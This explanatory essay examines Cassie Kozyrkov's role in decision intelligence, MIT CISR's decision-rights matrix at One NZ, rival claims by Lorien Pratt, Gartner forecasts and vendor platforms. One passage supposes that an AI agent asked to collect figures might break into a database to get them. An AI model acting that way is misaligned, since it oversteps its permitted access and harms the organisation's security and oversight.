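Kozyrkov's own advice treats AI as more than a tool. She told Fortt that leaders must choose "whom to trust or what to trust" when they delegate, which treats automated systems much like staff. At the INFORMS conference, she listed competence, integrity, benevolence and charisma as the pillars of trust in AI, but people don't expect integrity from an ordinary tool. Calling AI a tool rightly places purpose and responsibility with people, but it is misleading as a guide to how closely they should watch an AI agent.

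### Deciding when AI may decide

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, gives a more detailed answer. It sorts decisions by ambiguity and by risk, meaning the consequences of a mistake. Ambiguity covers how clearly data determines the answer and how far people agree on it, according to MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions*. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty agents.

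| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Grouping customers for a campaign | People set the rules in advance, AI acts, and a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | People set limits and handle exceptions while AI acts |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Ideas for a campaign | People and AI frame the task together, and people monitor the work |
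| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | Executives frame the decision and learn from it, with AI in support |

MIT CISR and Kozyrkov agree that a person must remain accountable in every row. One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner; the chief financial officer, for example, owned one that reconciled accounts. Naming an owner is more practical than saying that humans are responsible, because it gives an investigator someone to ask. The company evidently doesn't need to call its agents tools to keep a human in charge, since it thinks of them as colleagues and its head of AI compares new ones to "very enthusiastic interns".

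Kozyrkov and One NZ differ over how much human control is needed when the stakes are high. Kozyrkov told Microsoft's podcast that a human needs to be in control of anything that "absolutely has to work". One NZ has a rule never to get a customer's price wrong, yet it lets AI agents act for customers within set limits. It reasons that having a human answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Kozyrkov's remark about calculators supports One NZ's approach. If a machine is more reliable at a well-defined task, high stakes are a reason to use it, and humans can keep control by setting the limits and stepping in when something unusual happens.

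The matrix also lets people work out their framing in conversation with the AI when risk is low, whereas Kozyrkov would have them think first. The looser approach seems harmless for a list of campaign ideas, but One NZ's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which the researchers regard as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. A team that got used to letting the AI suggest its goals when little was at stake could easily keep doing so for strategic decisions.

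The researchers based the matrix on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One NZ approved some of the material about itself. They did not compare companies that use the matrix with companies that don't. Someone also has to assign each decision to a row of the matrix before an agent starts work, and the agent's later steps can make that assignment wrong. For example, a request to collect figures may look routine, but the agent could break into a database to get them. A company would do better to judge the risk by everything the agent can access than by the task it was given.

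## Did Kozyrkov found the field, and how did the term spread?

Many companies now sell software that divides decisions between people and AI, and they often call it decision intelligence. Recent biographies describe Kozyrkov as the founder of the field, which could mean that she coined the name, started the practice at Google, or began the subject itself. She started the practice at Google but did not coin the name. Whether she began the subject is harder to judge, because other people were working on it before her and some of their methods are much older than the name.

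### Who used the name first

The phrase "decision intelligence" was in print by 1994, according to O'Reilly's *The Decision Intelligence Handbook* (2023). Its co-author Lorien Pratt, a computer scientist, has the best-known rival claim to Kozyrkov's. Pratt and Mark Zangari, a software architect, founded Quantellia, which sells decision software and training. In the handbook, Pratt writes that she and Zangari "invented DI in 2008" after hundreds of interviews with decision-makers, without knowing of the earlier uses of the phrase. Her claim therefore covers the method but not the phrase.

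They did not use the term at first either. Their December 2008 white paper was about designing decisions, and they called the work "decision engineering". Pratt gives no date for the change of name. In Diwo's *Defining Decision Intelligence* (2026), an interview on a software company's website, she said she began promoting "what would now be known as decision intelligence" in 2009. This suggests she was not yet calling it that. The interview is older than its April 2026 date, since Pratt mentions a book due out in 2022.

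Accounts differ on other details. Hill writes in *Quantellia*, a promotional profile for the magazine CIO TechWorld, that Pratt and Zangari interviewed dozens of people, not hundreds, and founded the company in 2010. The handbook lists the 2008 paper as Quantellia's, so they may have used the company's name before formally setting it up. Whichever date is right, they were at work years before Google adopted the term.

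Mastercard also used the term before Google did. In November 2016, it launched a service called Decision Intelligence to help banks judge card payments as they happen (Van Looveren, 2016, *AI has to help MasterCard fight fraud*). One aim was to reduce false declines, in which a bank refuses a genuine purchase (ATM Marketplace, 2016, *MasterCard to use AI for fraud detection*). Here the term was a product name, and neither report connects the product with Pratt's method.

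Decision intelligence already had an encyclopedia entry when Kozyrkov explained decision intelligence engineering on GCP Podcast in May 2018, and the hosts linked to that entry in their episode notes. The AI Agent Knowledge Base, an online reference work, wrongly credits her with coining the term at Google.

### How the biographies changed

The 2018 biography on GCP Podcast called Kozyrkov "the innovator behind the practice of Decision Intelligence Engineering at Google". The history of her courses and consulting service supports this modest claim. By 2020, a speaker's page for the Webit conference described her as "the force behind bringing the practice" to Google, and the Alliance for Decision Education's *Decision Scope, Artificial Intelligence, and Magic Spells* introduces her in nearly the same words. This later wording implies that the practice already existed outside Google, at least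 as an idea.

The 2023 ACLI biography was the first of these to use the word "founded". It said Kozyrkov "founded the field of Decision Intelligence at Google", which could still mean that she established the field inside the company. The biography for the 2025 INFORMS conference describes her as "best known for founding the field" and mentions Google only as her former employer. The later claim is much larger, although she had left Google in the meantime and had done nothing new there to justify it.

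Speakers or their agents usually supply these biographies, and organisers often shorten them, so some of the change may be due to careless editing. A biography is also weaker evidence of what Kozyrkov believes than her own writing. In her 2019 essay, she called decision intelligence a new academic discipline, which is a claim about its age, not its founder.

Pratt credits Kozyrkov with spreading decision intelligence. In *Link*, her first book on the subject, Pratt (2019) cites Kozyrkov for training thousands of Google engineers in it, though she gets Kozyrkov's job title slightly wrong. She also lists Google among the companies that treat it as a core capability. In the handbook, Pratt and her co-author call Kozyrkov "another important DI thought leader" and agree with her mixture of behavioural science and statistics.

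Pratt was firmer about the order of events in the interview with Diwo, saying she had been "pretty alone" for a few years before Kozyrkov, the research firm Gartner and others "picked up on it". This could mean that Kozyrkov got the idea from her, but Pratt offered no evidence of that. Kozyrkov's studies and her work with Google's statisticians are enough to explain her method, so she could have borrowed only the name.

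### Pratt's causal diagrams

Pratt's method looks quite different from Kozyrkov's. Its main tool is the causal decision diagram, a drawing of how an action leads to an outcome. In the handbook's short version, a team first lists the outcomes it wants, picks about three and makes them precise enough to measure. It then lists possible actions and draws boxes and arrows for the chain of events linking those actions to the outcomes. The team waits until after this step to ask analysts which data or models could help it understand each arrow better.

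For example, suppose a café sells 200 coffees a day at £3.00, and each costs £1.00 to make, for a daily profit of £400. The owner is considering raising the price to £3.30. The price is the action and the profit is the outcome. The number of coffees sold is an intermediate, a step between the two. The price at the café next door is an external, a factor that affects the result but that the owner can't control.

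If sales fall to 185 at the new price, profit rises to £425.50. If the café next door also cuts its price and sales fall to 165, profit drops to £379.50. Pratt calls working through such cases simulation, which a team can do by hand or with software. She compares it to a flight simulator, where a pilot can crash without hurting anyone.

Under Kozyrkov's procedure, an owner whose default action is to keep the old price needs a decision criterion before trying the new one. The owner can take it from the diagram, because at £3.30 the café has to sell at least 174 coffees a day to make as much as before. Setting the criterion in advance stops an owner who has grown fond of the higher price from deciding, after a trial that averaged 170, that 170 is close enough.

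The two methods therefore work well together, since a causal diagram can help people choose the criterion that Kozyrkov wants them to set early. But the diagram doesn't prevent an owner who wants to raise the price from drawing an optimistic arrow from price to sales. Committing to the estimates before the trial would at least make the optimism visible afterwards.

They disagree more seriously about what counts as a decision. For Kozyrkov, a computer that labels a photograph as a cat has executed a decision. The handbook calls this a "decision that" and excludes it, along with predictions such as a 20% chance of rain. It focuses on people choosing actions with the help of technology, and treats fully automated choices, such as Amazon's product recommendations, as useful but not central. Google wanted a discipline of decision intelligence largely because machine learning repeats a decision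 millions of times. The field that Pratt and Zangari may have founded in 2008 therefore differs somewhat from the one Kozyrkov taught.

### How the name spread

Kozyrkov had a large audience for her version. The biographies credit her with over half a million followers by 2023, and with more than 200 articles and live audiences in more than 40 countries by 2025. These figures are promotional, but other writers on the subject took up her ideas. The handbook uses her description of an action as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and so does *Why "Decision Intelligence"?*, a 2022 Towards Data Science article by Erik Balodis of the Bank of Canada.

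Balodis found three main versions of decision intelligence, Pratt's, Kozyrkov's and Gartner's, and complained that nobody had published an open, practical guide to applying any of them. He proposed a framework that combined all three. Two of its steps, holding a retrospective after a decision and keeping the documents for reuse, appear under almost the same names a year later in the handbook, which also quotes Balodis. People borrowing and revising one another's methods in this way is better evidence that a field exists than a claim in anyone's biography.

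Gartner, which advises companies on what technology to buy, brought the term to a wider business audience. In June 2020, it listed decision intelligence third among its top ten trends in data and analytics, and described it as combining several disciplines, including decision management and decision support (Gartner, 2020). The handbook credits *Link* for this attention. But Kozyrkov's essay came out in the same year as *Link*, and Gartner's announcement mentions neither woman, so neither the timing nor the announcement shows whose work mattered more.

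In the announcement, Gartner also predicted that by 2023 more than 33% of large organisations would have analysts practising decision intelligence, including decision modelling. Gartner's *Striving to Become a Data-Driven Organization?* repeats the prediction in an advertisement for the firm's guides, and TechTarget's *Decision intelligence software boosted by analytics, AI* uses it to introduce an article about software. SHRM, an association for human resources managers, changed the prediction to a third of large organisations using decision intelligence platforms by 2023, which is about software rather than analysts. In June 2023, LexisNexis' *The Future of Decision Making* moved the date to 2024.

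Gartner does not appear to have checked whether the forecast came true. Its June 2025 predictions gave new figures for later years without reporting on the old one (Gartner, 2025). A check would have been difficult anyway, because the forecast did not define a large organisation or what an analyst had to do to be practising. An organisation with one analyst who drew one diagram might have counted.

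The closest thing to a check on Gartner's forecast is a survey of 2,800 managers, analysts and IT staff that CFO India published in August 2023. Most of their organisations were large (82% had more than 1,000 employees), and most companies expected to need at least ten years to make full use of decision intelligence. A company can employ one such analyst long before then, so the survey does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that the third of organisations Gartner described, if they existed, had made little progress with the method.

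Gartner now forecasts that AI agents will augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027. This forecast will be even harder to check, because the result depends on how one counts decisions. If a retailer's software resets 10,000 prices overnight and its managers make ten decisions the next day, machines have made 99.9% of the decisions. If decisions are weighted by the money at stake, the managers' ten could make up nearly all of the total.

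### What the vendors mean by it

By 2026 decision intelligence had a software market, and Gartner was ranking its vendors. *Magic Quadrant for Decision Intelligence Platforms*, a Gartner report by Pidsley, Idoine and three colleagues (2026), defines such a platform as software that supports, augments and automates the decisions of people or machines. It sorts the vendors into four groups, the best of which is "Leaders". IBM and Aera Technology both advertise their place among the Leaders. The report also describes how far each vendor's system acts without people.

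| Vendor | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| FICO, ACTICO | Acts by itself | Step in only when needed |
| Aera Technology, Decisions | Acts by itself | Review its decisions afterwards |
| CRIF, Faculty | Acts once it has approval | Approve each action explicitly |

These products still fall within Kozyrkov's subject even though they are automated, but companies buy them as platforms, whereas her discipline is something people learn. In *The shift to decision intelligence*, an October opinion piece for TechRadar, Padmanabhan (2026) presents the subject in the headline as a move from analytics to "real time activation". A reader who had met the term only there would be unlikely to guess that Kozyrkov's version begins with a person thinking, before any data arrives.

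The change also affects what framing means. Gartner requires every platform to let users frame a decision with defined inputs, flow and outputs. A bank could do this for its loans, with an applicant's income as an input and approval as an output, without deciding how many reliable borrowers it would refuse to avoid one who defaults. Kozyrkov considers that question the main part of framing.

The platforms could still help people follow her advice. Gartner also requires the platforms to log decisions and the logic behind them, which could create an outside record of a criterion that an executive would otherwise keep private. The executive would have to enter the criterion first, and the software cannot check whether it is sensible.

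Little public evidence shows that the products improve decisions. Pidsley and Idoine predict that by 2030 businesses will trust explicitly modelled decisions five times more than ungoverned ones and make them 80% faster. But they warn that the vendors ACTICO and Decisions have shown limited evidence of business value, and that only a small proportion of CRIF's customers use its platform directly. Trust and speed are also poor measures of decision quality, because people can trust a bad decision and make it quickly.

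Pratt complained in the Diwo interview that some companies were using the name just as a new label for AI, partly to escape AI's bad reputation at the time. She also thought that the uses for fully autonomous decisions were "pretty much tapped out" and that the value would come from AI working beside human experts. That prediction has held up poorly, as FICO and ACTICO now sell systems that need no routine human review. Her complaint about relabeling has held up better, although companies no longer need another name for AI to attract customers.

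### What the older fields had already done

Operations researchers have good reason to find all this familiar, because their field uses mathematical models to improve decisions, such as how many lorries a depot needs, and has had an American society since 1952. Camm and Watson (2023), in INFORMS's *Distinguishing the Profession of Operations Research in the Age of Analytics*, argue that the profession has always started from the problem rather than the data. They point to a video in which Kozyrkov names many disciplines that do decision science but leaves out operations research.

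Camm and Watson's account weakens two of the distinctions in Pratt's handbook. Pratt and her co-author present starting with the decision as a correction to how data teams work, but operations researchers already claimed to work this way. The handbook also contrasts the analytical methods of operations research with the simulation used in decision intelligence, but Camm and Watson list simulation among their profession's ordinary tools.

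Decision analysis has an equally strong case. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, an older thesis that went online in 2019, describes it as an engineering discipline that emerged in the mid-1960s and cites papers by Ronald Howard from 1966 and 1968. The journal Management Science, which began in 1954, did much to shape the discipline, according to *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis* (2020). Decision analysts already had ways to correct people's biases, and they distinguished a good decision from a lucky outcome.

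One of their techniques closely resembles part of Kozyrkov's procedure. To test whether a question is clear, a decision analyst imagines putting it to a clairvoyant. "Will it rain at Stanford next Monday?" fails because the clairvoyant would still need to know which part of the campus counted and between what hours. Kozyrkov asks decision-makers to imagine that they are all-knowing and to work out which facts they would use and where they would set their cut-off.

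Decision support systems, which are computer systems that help managers make decisions, also came well before the term "decision intelligence". *Accelerating Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Through Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) cites a 1978 book called *Management Decision Support Systems*. FICO, one of Gartner's Leaders in decision intelligence, is older still. It dates from 1956, so at least part of the new market consists of established companies under a new label.

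The best reply is that nobody had needed to combine these subjects with machine learning on Google's scale. An operations researcher in the 1960s could write down the rule a computer would follow, so older courses in decision analysis did not have to teach managers or engineers how choosing and labelling examples would shape a system's decisions.

This makes the combination new, although most of its parts already existed. Pratt accepts that her own version also built on earlier work, and the handbook calls it a natural descendant of decision analysis, with simulation, data and AI added. By that standard, Kozyrkov founded a branch of an older subject and a way of teaching it. That is a considerable achievement, but "founder of the field" suggests that little existed before.

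Practitioners of the older fields were also bad at explaining what they did. Camm and Watson admit that most people have no idea what operations research is, and each had earlier wanted to rename it, one as analytics and the other as AI. In a survey of 1,892 INFORMS members, 30% said operations research was part of analytics, while 29% said analytics was part of operations research. Camm and Watson now propose "decision science", which is close to the name Kozyrkov would have preferred for her own discipline.
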